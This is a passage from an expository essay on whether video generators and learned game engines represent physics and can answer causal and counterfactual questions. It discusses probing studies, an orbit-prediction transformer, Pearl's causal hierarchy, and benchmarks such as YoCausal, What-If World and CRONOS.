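Probes on the compressed clips, before the network had processed them, scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the network constructs the physical signal. The compressed clip must already contain the event, since the decoder can redraw it from there, so the network constructs only the signal's form, by making existing information readable by a weighted sum. In the Othello experiments, even an untrained network made some information readable in this way. The main comparisons by Esmati and colleagues don't include an untrained generator, so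 it is hard to say how much of the 81 per cent comes from training.

The probes could recover quantities as well as yes-or-no answers. On Kang and colleagues' clips of falling balls, they recovered a ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators ($R^2$ of at least 0.99). For starting speed, $R^2$ was 0.88 for WAN-1.3B and about 0.99 for the other two. Esmati and colleagues suggest that WAN-1.3B, which has the narrowest layers, keeps the broad structure of an event and drops fine detail. That would explain why it does best on plausibility and worst on speed, though three generators are too few to establish a trend.

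Other work from the same year points in the same direction. Esmati and colleagues report that Tang, Zhong and Ding (*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*) found similar signals in CogVideoX-2B just by adding random noise to compressed clips. Joseph and colleagues (*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*) found that physical information in V-JEPA becomes readable about halfway through the network. The generators follow the same pattern, and in WAN-1.3B the information was most readable at layer 22 of 30.

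The strength of the signal depends on the method. Noise recovered with 20 reversed steps instead of 100 still produced a recognisable clip, but the probes' accuracy fell from 82 to 57 per cent. Esmati and colleagues take this to mean that the physical information is tied to the exact path between noise and clip. But Tang and colleagues found some of it without following that path, so following it probably strengthens the signal rather than creating it.

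### Readable layers and sensitive layers

A fact that probes can read from a network may still have no effect on the picture, so Esmati and colleagues also disturbed the networks. As a generator produced a clip, they added random noise to one layer's output at every denoising step. They then ran the finished clip through the sampler in reverse and used their probes to judge how much less plausible it had become.

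The layers where disturbance did the most damage were not the ones where the physics was easiest to read. In WAN-1.3B, the most damaging layers to disturb were 3 to 5, while the physics was easiest to read at layer 22. CogVideoX-2B was also most sensitive in its early layers, and LTX-2B was more sensitive at both ends than in the middle. The researchers think the early layers establish the physical structure, which later layers carry forward and make easier to read.

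Another explanation is that damage to an early layer spoils everything computed after it, whatever that layer does. Random noise destroys textures and outlines along with any information about physics. In the Othello experiments, by contrast, researchers changed one disc in the network's representation and predicted exactly which moves should become legal. A similar experiment here would be to raise the represented speed of a ball and check whether the drawn ball moves faster by the right amount while its colour and surroundings stay the same. Without that experiment, we know that these facts can be decoded, but not whether the generators use them.

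Esmati and colleagues write that linear probes don't imply that a model explicitly represents physical laws, and they describe their results as correlational overall, with only partial causal evidence from the disturbances. A network could represent the state of a scene, such as a ball's position and speed, without representing the law that connects that state to the next one.

### Orbits without gravity

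Planets offer a cleaner test of whether a model has learned a physical law, because Newton's law of gravitation is short and exact. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It took lists of coordinates as input, not video, and predicted each planet's next position. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

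In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler could also predict where planets would be, because he had discovered that they move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that depends on their masses and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer could do more than predict orbits, as Kepler had, by training it a little further to predict forces. They showed it 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, reasoning that a network that already used Newton's law would need few examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

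They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of a mass and did not include distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

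It is fair to object that part of this test depends on a planet's mass, which the coordinates barely reveal because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a sun. A perfect predictor of orbits therefore doesn't need to track mass, even though the force depends on it, just as a perfect predictor of the chest game doesn't need to track gold that nobody ever sees. But a planet's mass stays constant as it orbits, and the force always points towards the sun, so a network that understood gravity should at least have got the direction right and made the force grow correctly as the planet came closer.

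The researchers ran a similar test on Othello models. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the models to predict labels from a few examples. The models tended to give different positions the same label if both allowed the same next moves. This resembles the first step in building causal states, which groups pasts by the next observation alone. The full board is readable in some Othello models, but these models apparently did not rely on it when they had to learn something new.

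### Changing how the model sees the planets

Vafa and colleagues' negative result may depend on their training set-up. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the way the transformer received its coordinates. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin started with an unrelated list of random numbers, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. The trained network had learned this only partly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network can't compute a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent how far the planet is from the sun.

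Using fewer bins helps, and so does giving the network plain numbers. With plain numbers, however, small errors build up when the network continues from its own predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be why bins had worked better for Vafa and colleagues. They reduced the build-up by adding noise to the past positions during training. GameNGen's developers used the same remedy for degrading pictures. With the added noise, predictions from plain numbers were better than predictions from bins at every amount of data Liu and colleagues tried.

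Their last change was to shorten the context window. Newton's law needs very little history. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $M$ the sun's mass and $\tau$ a short time between observations, then

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \tau^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{\lvert\mathbf{r}_t\rvert^3}$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. This calculation needs only two past positions. A transformer with a long window can avoid it by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continuing the curve. Liu and colleagues found that transformers with long windows did this, while those that saw only the most recent positions developed representations of the force.

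So a generic transformer can learn something like Newton's law from trajectories, and the original failure doesn't reveal a limit on prediction itself. But each of Liu and colleagues' systems had one planet and a sun of fixed strength, so the network never had to deal with unknown masses. Representing the force in that setting is easier than predicting forces across thousands of different solar systems, as Vafa and colleagues had required.

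The result also poses a problem for designers of video generators. In the common design, every part of a clip can draw on every other part, so the network can continue a curved path without computing the forces that bend it. Limiting the network to a short window of frames would prevent this, but it would also cut off the frames in which the player picked up the key. A generator that has to track both mechanics and hidden facts may need a different kind of memory for each.

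### How a generator can encode an event correctly and draw it wrongly

Probes of WAN-1.3B classify events as possible or impossible with 81 per cent accuracy, while a larger model from the same family gets about a third of the available score for continuing videos of real experiments. These results are compatible, partly because the probing experiments include the whole event in the input. If a ball vanishes halfway through, the network can compare the frames with and without it. When the generator makes its own clip, it starts from noise and has no finished event to work from. People have the same difficulty, in that most would notice if spilled milk moved wrongly in a film, but few could draw the correct splash.

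At each denoising step, the generator is trained to recover the clip behind the noise, whatever that clip shows, so training does not require it to reject impossible events. If a partly denoised clip shows a ball disappearing, the best prediction is one that completes the disappearance. To make that prediction, the network needs to represent the disappearance, and a probe can use this representation to label the clip impossible. The generator can therefore contain a reliable sign that an event is impossible and still generate the event.

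Suppose a generator trained on balls with speeds between 2.5 and 4 receives three frames of a ball moving at 1.5, then draws it moving at 2.5. The early layers may have encoded the speed correctly, while the layers that draw the next frames were trained only on faster balls. Or the network may have encoded the wrong speed from the start. Kang and colleagues' measurements of the output can't distinguish between these explanations. A probe on their generators could, because it would read 1.5 in the first case and something nearer 2.5 in the second.

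A model's continuation also depends partly on chance, since different noise leads to different endings. NVIDIA's developers had their largest Cosmos model produce several continuations of each experiment and kept the one rated highest by another system, whose ratings draw on V-JEPA 2. Selection raised the score from 43.8 to 48.9 with a single starting frame, and from 59.7 to 63.4 with video. The model could evidently produce better continuations than it usually did, and the rating system could identify some of them. But selection closed only about a tenth of the gap to a second real take of the same experiment, so either the right continuation was rarely among the candidates or the rating system often failed to pick it.

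## Whether generators can answer questions about causes and counterfactuals

A generator could predict its recordings perfectly and still mislead anyone who uses it to decide how to act in the world they show. The recordings show what happened after people chose to act, often for reasons the camera missed. They may contain no evidence about what would happen if someone did the same thing for a different reason, or about how a particular recorded episode would have gone if something had been different.

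### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. At the level of *observing*, we ask what one fact tells us about another, as when we see a player press the button and estimate the chance that the chest will open. At the level of *intervening*, we ask what happens if someone sets a variable from outside. At the level of *imagining otherwise*, we ask counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different.

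*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population of patients in which the answers at the three levels are very different. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have, so about three-quarters of the people who take the drug are resistant.

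| Level | Quantity | Question about the drug | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | $P(y \mid x)$ | How many of those who took it survived? | 74% |
| Intervening | $P(y \mid do(x))$ | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
| Imagining otherwise | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ | Of those who died without it, how many would have survived with it? | 2% |

The notation $do(x)$ marks an intervention that sets the variable to $x$, and $y_x$ is the outcome in a world where that happened. The drug looks valuable in the hospital's records because only 32 per cent of the patients who went without it survived. Yet 40 per cent of all patients would survive if nobody took it, compared with 25 per cent if everybody did. Of the patients who died without the drug, an even smaller share would have survived with it, because nearly all of them were non-resistant.

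All three answers come from one *structural causal model*. It consists of background facts, such as who is resistant, with their probabilities, and a rule for calculating every other variable from those facts and the variables that affect it. Someone who has the whole model can calculate anything at any level, but a scientist or a generator usually has only data that the model produced.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such data generally do not settle questions at a higher level. For any true model, some other model matches it on every observation but predicts a different effect for some intervention. For almost every model, another matches it on all observations and all interventions but gives a different answer to some counterfactual question. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. More data of the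 same kind, or a bigger computer, can't remove either ambiguity.

Assumptions can, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not make causal inference impossible. In the example of a hundred players, of whom 40 held the key, the recordings showed that presses with the key always opened the chest and presses without it never did. If we assume that nothing except the key influences both the press and the lid, we can weight these two rates by how many players held the key:

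$$P(\text{open} \mid do(\text{press})) = 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4$$

This gives the correct 40 per cent without an experiment. But the assumption came from us, not the recordings, and the calculation required a record of who had the key.

### When every recorded press opens the chest

The gap between observing and intervening is widest if the recorded players never make a mistake. Suppose half of them hold the key, and players press the button only when they hold it. The chest then opens after every recorded press, but if we made all the players press, it would open for only half of them:

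$$P(\text{open} \mid \text{press}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{open} \mid do(\text{press})) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$$

A learned game engine whose context window no longer includes the pick-up can then open the chest for every player who presses the button and still make no errors on the recordings.

In ordinary use, the flaw could stay hidden for a long time. Users who remember whether they took the key will press under the same conditions as the recorded players did, so the engine will show them the right result. But if a curious user presses without the key to see what happens, the result will be wrong. The same will happen to a robot that practises inside the engine by trial and error, and the robot might learn that keys are unnecessary.

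A longer memory would not be enough to correct this. Nobody in these recordings tries to open the chest without the key, so even an engine that still has a record of the player leaving the key behind has no example of what comes next. The recordings fit a game in which the chest has a lock, but they fit equally well a game in which it opens for anybody and the players only believe they need a key. Which outcome the engine renders will therefore depend on its architecture and on what it learned from other locks.

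### What random key presses repair

The usual remedy is to choose the action at random. If a coin flip decides whether each recorded player presses, pressing carries no information about the key, and the chest opens after half of the recorded presses, which is also the rate under intervention. Clinical trials assign patients to a drug at random for the same reason. Random presses also supply the missing examples of players who press without the key, so an engine that still has the pick-up in its window can learn the actual rule.

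Developers of learned game engines can apply this remedy more easily than doctors can, since an automatic player can be programmed to take any action. But a mixture of random and skilled play, such as GameNGen's recordings, may not help much. Suppose 1,000 players reach the chest, half of them with the key. A hundred press or wait at random, and the other 900 press only if they have the key. The random players press 50 times and open the chest 25 times. The skilled players press 450 times and always open it. In total, 475 of 500 presses succeed, so an engine without a record of the key would still learn a success rate of 95 per cent, although pressing would open the chest for only 50 per cent of all players.

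The engine could do better if it could tell the two kinds of player apart, perhaps by the random players' tendency to walk into walls. Karvonen's chess models inferred players' skill from their moves, so a model can learn this kind of distinction. But the engine would then need to respond to a human user's press as it does to a random player's, and a user who has walked competently to the chest looks much more like a skilled player.

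Random play also seldom reaches the interesting situations. If getting to the chest takes 20 correct choices among four keys, random presses will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Developers can avoid this by having a skilled player walk to the chest and randomising only the key press there.

Randomisation gives an engine only the correct average. An engine that no longer tracks the key will learn to open the chest after half of all presses, but it still can't determine which players should succeed.

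### When a model takes its own choice as evidence

The same confusion can affect a model that chooses actions itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a sequence model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks either box with equal probability and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

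They trace it to one factor in the calculation. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the outcome. The probability of $\theta$ after someone acts depends on who chose the action:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the chance that the expert would take action $a$ if $\theta$ were true. The calculation should include this factor when the expert chose the action, because the expert knew $\theta$. It should leave it out when the model generated the action without access to $\theta$, because the action is then no evidence about $\theta$.

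A model that counts its own choices as evidence can rate an option more highly after it fails. In a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, an expert plays five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine in 60 per cent of rounds and each of the others in 10 per cent. Suppose a model imitating the expert tries machine 3 and loses. Losing is three times as likely on a bad machine, so the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one of the others, should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best, so a model that counts its own choice as evidence also multiplies the odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds that machine 3 is the best.

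Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model that counted its own choices as evidence got stuck mainly on a wrong machine in two runs. With the factor for its own choices removed, the model ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three. So few runs only illustrate the effect, but the arithmetic explains why it occurs.

A video generator that invents an entire clip can avoid the harmful version of this error. If it shows a player pressing the button, it can also invent a player who already has the key, and its clips will match the recordings. The problem arises when the action and the world come from different sources. In Ortega and colleagues' examples, the model supplies the action and a real environment responds. With a learned game engine, the user supplies the action and the model responds. GameNGen makes this kind of error when it generates enemies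 because the player is shooting.

If the observations reveal the hidden fact, who chose the action doesn't matter. A key icon that stays on the screen would prevent the error at the chest. Collecting more recordings of the expert would not, even if they included every possible sequence of events, because the expert's knowledge influenced the choices in all of them. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model take its own actions during training. It learns to predict how the environment responds, while an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what the right action would have been. They describe achieving the same result from recordings alone as an open problem.

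The correction also depends on knowing what affects what. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the model would be right to be certain, but the expert's recordings would look the same.

### Gold that was there all along

Choosing actions at random does not narrow the gap between predicting what an intervention will do and working out what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a chest in a game contains gold half the time when opened. One version of the game flips a coin when it creates the chest and stores the result, while another flips the coin when the lid opens.

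Recordings of the two games look alike. Experiments on the opening time don't help either, because half the players find gold in both games whether we make them open the chest after 5 seconds or after 50. Now take a player who opened the chest after ten seconds and found gold. Would it have held gold if the player had opened it a second later? If the program stored the result, the answer is certainly yes. If it draws the result at opening, a later opening would have used a different coin flip:

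$$P(\text{gold}_{11} \mid \text{gold}_{10}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{fixed at creation} \\ \tfrac12 & \text{drawn at opening} \end{cases}$$

Each chest opens only once, so no episode contains both outcomes. A generator trained on a million randomised openings from the first game would receive the same data as one trained on the second, apart from chance variation. Any answer it learned to give would be wrong for at least one of the games.

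The gold follows a definite rule in the recorded game, but the recordings don't show what that rule is. The statue behind the closed door is different because there might be no definite fact about it in a generator's own world.

Experiments can still settle many ordinary counterfactuals. If they show that a press with the key always opens the chest, that a press without it never does, and that nothing else affects the lid, we know that any player who opened the chest would have failed without the key. Bareinboim and colleagues give a similar exception, in which one variable copies another. Such exceptions have zero probability among models drawn at random, but game designers choose their rules deliberately, and they often make locks completely reliable and leave only the gold to chance. In a game like that, the theorem is a serious obstacle to answering counterfactual questions about the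 gold but hardly affects those about the key.

### Infer, change, rerun

Answering a counterfactual question with a structural causal model takes three steps. We infer the background facts from what happened in the episode, change the one thing we are asking about, and rerun the model's rules with the same background facts.

Inferring the background facts is what distinguishes this from an ordinary experiment. Suppose another character secretly unlocks one chest in ten. Doing so leaves scratches on the lock 80 per cent of the time, while 5 per cent of the other chests have scratches from ordinary wear. A player with the key presses the button, the chest opens, and we see scratches on the lock. The chance that someone had already unlocked it is

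$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

We now take away the key, leave the lock as it was and rerun the button press. The chest opens if someone had already unlocked it, so the chance that it would have opened without the key is 64 per cent. For an episode with no scratches, the same calculation gives about 2 per cent. If players without keys pressed the buttons of randomly chosen chests, an average of 10 per cent would open, which is the wrong answer in both cases.

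A learned game engine lets a user explore some counterfactual questions by returning to an earlier frame and pressing a different key. But the new run starts from frames recorded before the outcome, so it doesn't use anything the outcome revealed. Suppose a chest has an even chance of containing gold, and a player opens it after ten seconds and finds some. If the player rewinds and opens it at eleven seconds instead, an accurate engine will show gold half the time. That is correct if the game draws the contents when the chest is opened, but if the game fixes them in advance, the chest should contain gold every time.

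### Why the same noise does not give the same world

Diffusion generators seem able to perform all three steps. Esmati and colleagues ran samplers backwards to find the starting noise that would produce existing clips. We could do this for the clip in which the player found gold, change the opening time in the prompt from ten seconds to eleven, and run the sampler forwards from the same noise. The new clip might keep the original wallpaper and lighting, and so look like the same episode with one change.

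But the noise belongs to the sampler, and training doesn't tie it to the game's coin flip. Suppose we reduce the clip to a single number, $-1$ for an empty chest and $+1$ for gold. The sampler starts from a random number and moves it smoothly towards one of these values. Paths along a line can't cross, so if gold and no gold are equally likely, all starting numbers below zero end at $-1$ and all those above zero end at $+1$. The chance of gold is the same for every opening time, so a perfectly trained sampler always divides the starting numbers at zero. Reusing the noise from a clip with gold will therefore always produce gold again. This is the right answer if the game fixes the gold at creation, but the sampler would give the same answer for the other game.

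We could also alter the sampler so that it multiplies the noise by $-1$ whenever the opening time is an odd number of seconds. Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the generated clips would have the same statistics as before, and no comparison with the recordings could detect the change. But if we reused the noise, changing the opening time from ten seconds to eleven would now make the gold vanish. Training cannot favour either sampler, because both predict every observation and the effects of every intervention equally well. They differ only in how they pair outcomes across opening times, which is information about Pearl's third level.

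Rewinding thus gives a different answer from reusing the noise, even with the same trained network, and each method happens to suit a different game. This problem disappears if chance plays no part in the answer, as with a completely reliable lock. Any noise will then give the right answer, provided the generator has learned how the lock works, though reusing the original noise may help keep the scenery the same.

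### Films played backwards

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" more loosely than Pearl does. Counterfactual world modelling, for example, is a method for extracting structure from a predictor by editing its input. Three recent benchmark papers also use the word, but none of them covers questions about how a finished episode would have gone otherwise.

In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) call a film played backwards a counterfactual sample. They took the idea from a study in which reversed films surprised infants more if the films showed one thing causing another. Generators don't visibly react, so the researchers measured how well they remove noise. They made reversed copies of 1,232 real videos of everyday events, physics experiments, human actions and animals. They then added the same noise to both versions, at ten levels, and compared each generator's average errors. A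 larger error suggests that the generator assigns the clip a lower probability.

The *Reverse Surprise Index* is the share of videos for which the reversed version gives the larger error, so a generator with no sense of direction should score about 50 per cent. Some processes look odd in reverse for reasons other than cause and effect, so the researchers had an AI model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, sort the videos by whether they showed one event visibly causing another. The *Causality Cognition Index* is the difference between a generator's scores on the two groups:

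$$\text{CCI} = \text{RSI}(\text{causal videos}) - \text{RSI}(\text{other videos})$$

Xie and colleagues tested 13 open video generators and asked people to pick out the reversed clips as well.

| | RSI, all videos | RSI, causal | RSI, other | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | -0.2 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.2% | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 |
| HunyuanVideo | 52.1% | 51.2% | 51.4% | -0.3 |
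| Wan2.1-1.3B | 45.5% | 46.9% | 41.6% | 5.4 |
| AnimateDiff-SDXL | 41.2% | 38.9% | 44.0% | -5.1 |
| People | 79.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |

LTX-Video-2B was the best at telling forward from backward, but did no better on causal videos than on the others. Xie and colleagues conclude that perceiving the direction of time is not the same as understanding causes. Wan2.1-14B had the highest Causality Cognition Index of any generator, about two-thirds of the human figure. That ratio makes the model look better than it is, because it scored only 55 per cent on the causal videos, compared with 85 for people. Wan2.1-1.3B did nearly as well on the index, even though most reversed causal videos were easier for it than the originals. Its score was positive only because it did even worse on the other videos. For this reason, the researchers warn against reading the index on its own.

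Seven of the 13 generators scored below 50 per cent overall. On the 500 videos of everyday events, 11 generators had lower error on the reversed version more than 60 per cent of the time, and HunyuanVideo did so 74 per cent of the time. A generator insensitive to the direction of time would do so close to 50 per cent of the time. Xie and colleagues suggest that low-scoring generators have learned local smoothness but not the direction of time, which could produce a slight preference for reversed clips. A preference this strong suggests that something else about the clips affects the error, such as how motion or blur is distributed over their length. Subtracting one group's score from the other's removes such effects only if they are equally strong in both. The two groups do have nearly the same amount of motion, which is some reassurance.

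The index still appears to capture something about what generators produce. Forty people compared clips that the 13 generators made from the same prompts and judged which showed more plausible causes and effects. Their ranking agreed with YoCausal's combined ranking on 65 of the 78 pairs of generators. A ranking by visual beauty agreed on only 43.

YoCausal tests what Pearl calls observing, because it measures the probability that a generator assigns to a film, and a film shows only what happened. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on visible cause and effect and set interventions aside. In the chest example, the forward film shows a hand pressing the button and then the lid opening, while the reversed film shows the lid closing and then the hand leaving the button. A generator that opens the chest for everybody could assign the reversed film as low a probability as a generator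 that had learned about the key. It could therefore score well and still give the wrong answer about what happens when a player without the key presses the button.

### Two prompts from one frame

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing interventions. It took real frames from recordings of car journeys and robot arms, each from just before an action began, and paired each frame with two prompts that differ in one physical respect. In one pair, a grey van is driving alongside the camera car, which then accelerates hard in one prompt and brakes hard in the other. The prompts leave out which vehicle ends up in front, so the generator has to infer this. WorldState-Bench also used paired clips, but its prompts included the consequence.

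The benchmark has 319 pairs. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first checks whether each clip shows the requested action, obeys basic physics and keeps the scene stable. It then checks whether the two clips in a pair show actions that differ as requested, movements that separate in a physically sensible way, matching backgrounds, and final states that differ in the right direction. The judge agreed with human labels on 82 per cent of decisions, close to the 84 per cent agreement between people.

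| Generator | Physics right, single clip | Physics right, pair | Outcomes differ correctly | Average of the four paired checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 70.5% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 51.7% |
| Veo 3.1 | 69.7% | 40.1% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 74.0% | 28.8% | 32.0% | 41.8% |
| Kling 3.0 | 65.5% | 23.8% | 21.0% | 38.6% |
| Wan2.2-5B | 52.0% | 14.1% | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 64.4% | 12.2% | 10.7% | 27.0% |

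Cai and colleagues use the average in the last column as their main score, but it makes weak generators look better than they are. A generator that produced the same clip despite the changed word would score 25 per cent, because it would fail three of the checks but its backgrounds would match perfectly. HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored 27 per cent. The share of pairs whose outcomes differ correctly is more informative, and no generator reached half on that measure.

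Cai and colleagues emphasise pairs in which both clips look fine alone but fail together, as when gentle and hard braking stop the car at the same spot. Such pairs exist, but most of the pairs that failed also had a fault that the judge could see in at least one clip by itself. The nine generators made about 2,900 pairs, and in only 314 did both clips pass every check applied to each clip by itself. In 8 per cent of those 314, the outcomes failed to differ as they should.

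Results depended heavily on what the prompts changed. When they changed how hard or how far something moved, outcomes differed correctly in 40 per cent of pairs. The figure was 31 per cent for where the action was applied, 24 per cent for materials, about 15 per cent each for obstacles, timing and the slipperiness of a surface, and 7 per cent for an object's mass. Cai and colleagues think generators respond to changes with obvious visual effects, and point out that a light cup and a heavy block can look identical in the first frame. Mass is hidden state in that sense, although the prompt describes it.

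The difference between observing and intervening might also contribute. Drivers slow down on ice, so films of icy roads show many cars braking gently from low speed and few braking hard from high speed. A generator that had learned what usually accompanies the word "icy" could therefore show a cautious driver stopping smoothly, whereas the benchmark tests what ice does to a car that brakes just as hard. Cai and colleagues don't test this explanation, but one could by training the same generator on simulated journeys in which speed and braking were independent of the weather.

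Despite its name, What-If World doesn't test counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. The generator makes both clips from the same starting frame, without using the result of one to produce the other. If the van hits a patch of oil in the first clip, nothing requires the oil to be there in the second.

### One event in many scenes

In *CRONOS*, Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026) test what they call counterfactual physical consistency. They used a realistic graphics engine to film three simple events: an object rolling off an edge, two objects colliding, and an object passing behind another and reappearing. They then filmed each event again with one thing changed: the camera position, the surroundings, the type of object or its appearance. For the third event, they kept the camera fixed. A generator receives the opening frame, or in some tests five frames, and has to continue the film.

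For each set-up, the researchers simulated three possible outcomes with different physical parameters and compared the generated clip with the closest one. This avoids a problem in Physics-IQ, where a clip can lose marks because a ball bounces in a different but possible way. A clip succeeds only if it passes every check. These include whether the background stays stable, the motion is realistic, objects keep their shape and appearance, and an AI judge accepts the physics.

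The best of eight open generators, MiniMax-H3, succeeded in 36 per cent of clips. Cosmos3-Super succeeded in 30 per cent when it received five frames, and the others ranged from 1 to 23 per cent. More parameters did not help in Cosmos2.5, the only family that allowed a comparison of two sizes. The 2-billion-parameter model succeeded in 23 per cent of clips and the 14-billion-parameter model in 14 per cent.

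To measure consistency, Begiristain and colleagues calculate how much the quality $q$ of a generator's clips varies between versions of an event, and divide by how much quality typically varies when a generator continues the same film from different random noise:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{average } \lvert q_i - q_j \rvert \text{ between versions}}{\text{average } \lvert q_s - q_{s'} \rvert \text{ between noise samples}}$$

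A value above 1 means that changing the scene affects quality more than changing the noise does. Changes in an object's appearance affected quality least, though for two of the weakest generators even a new colour had at least as much effect as new noise. Moving the camera caused large differences in every generator, although it does not change the event. This is a reason to doubt that these generators work from a stable three-dimensional scene, and it fits the objection that an impressive clip may depend on a familiar point of view.

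Sensitivity compares how good the clips are and ignores whether they show the same thing happening, as the researchers note. A generator that was equally bad in every version would have a sensitivity of zero. The generators with the highest success rates also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, so consistent failure doesn't explain the ranking. But the measure can't show whether a generator has learned what depends on what. If we filmed the chest from four angles and a generator opened it for a keyless player each time, with equally clean pictures and plausible motion, it would count as perfectly consistent.

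CRONOS therefore measures how robust a generator's predictions are to changes in the input scene. Its researchers intervene by changing settings in the graphics engine, but they never score the difference that an intervention should make to the outcome. Poor robustness still matters for causal questions, because a generator whose competence depends on the camera angle would be unreliable at any of Pearl's levels.

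### A test with saved games

To test a generator on real counterfactuals, we would have to show it a finished episode and ask for the same episode with one thing changed. To grade its answer, we would need to know what would have happened after that change. We can find out in a hand-written game, because a saved copy preserves the facts that aren't shown on screen. For example, we could save the game in front of a chest, open the lid after ten seconds, then reload and open it after eleven.

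The two branches will always agree if the program fixed the gold when it created the chest, but only half the time if it draws the gold at opening. For each version of the game, we could train one generator on single episodes and another on pairs of branches, with the finished first branch as context for the second. The generator trained on single episodes would learn the same behaviour from both games, so it could not match the correct rate of agreement in each. If a generator trained on pairs also failed, a lack of information would not explain the failure.

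Pairs of training videos that start from the same state and differ only in one action are easy to make in a game but impossible to film in the real world. Street footage will never show the same car reaching the same patch of ice twice with only the driver's use of the pedals changed, because other conditions, including ones the camera doesn't record, will also differ.

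## Getting answers out of a generator

Even a perfect test needs a way to get a generator that produces only video to answer a question asked in words. Researchers have tried running the generator forward, posing the question as a video to complete, disturbing the input, and training another network to report what the generator represents. In each case, something other than the generator contributes to the answer, and how much it contributes affects what a correct answer proves.

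### Running the world forward

With a learned game engine, we can look for the key by pressing the button and watching the lid. As with the statue behind the closed door, we rerun the engine from saved frames and count the endings. If the lid opens with probability $p$, the share of openings we count in $n$ runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an outcome has an even chance of occurring, the standard error of its estimated frequency over 100 runs is 0.05, so it will usually occur in 40 to 60 of them. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. An outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each run has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 runs.

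More runs reduce only the sampling error. For the engine that opens the lid after 95 per cent of presses, the standard error is only 0.02, but its answer for a player without the key is still wrong. An engine's small errors also build up over long runs.

Rollouts can show us only facts that some action would reveal, and we have to know which action that is. An open lid doesn't prove that the player has the key if another character may have unlocked the chest, so we might also walk the player up to a guard who admits only key-holders. We choose the test and interpret the frames, but the engine alone determines what the lid does. As the example of the gold showed, we learn what pressing a button would do now, not how a finished episode would have gone otherwise.

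Some generators give probabilities without any counting. Kotar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration*, trained a predictor called Ψ on 3 million video clips. It can take any set of patches from two nearby frames and output a probability for each possible content $v$ of any other patch. The uncertainty of a patch is then

$$H = -\sum_v \Psi(v)\,\log \Psi(v)$$

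In a film of a walking camel, uncertainty about the next frame was highest around the camel's legs and edges, and it fell as the researchers revealed patches of the real frame. For the wooden chest, high uncertainty about the lid might mean the predictor can't tell whether it will open, but uncertainty about the wood grain would also raise the measured uncertainty.

Predicting all the patches at once also treats them as independent. If the lid covers four patches and each has an even chance of showing it open, only one sample in eight will show the lid entirely open or entirely shut. Ψ has to generate the patches one after another to get a coherent picture, so we again have to count runs.

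### Asking for a video

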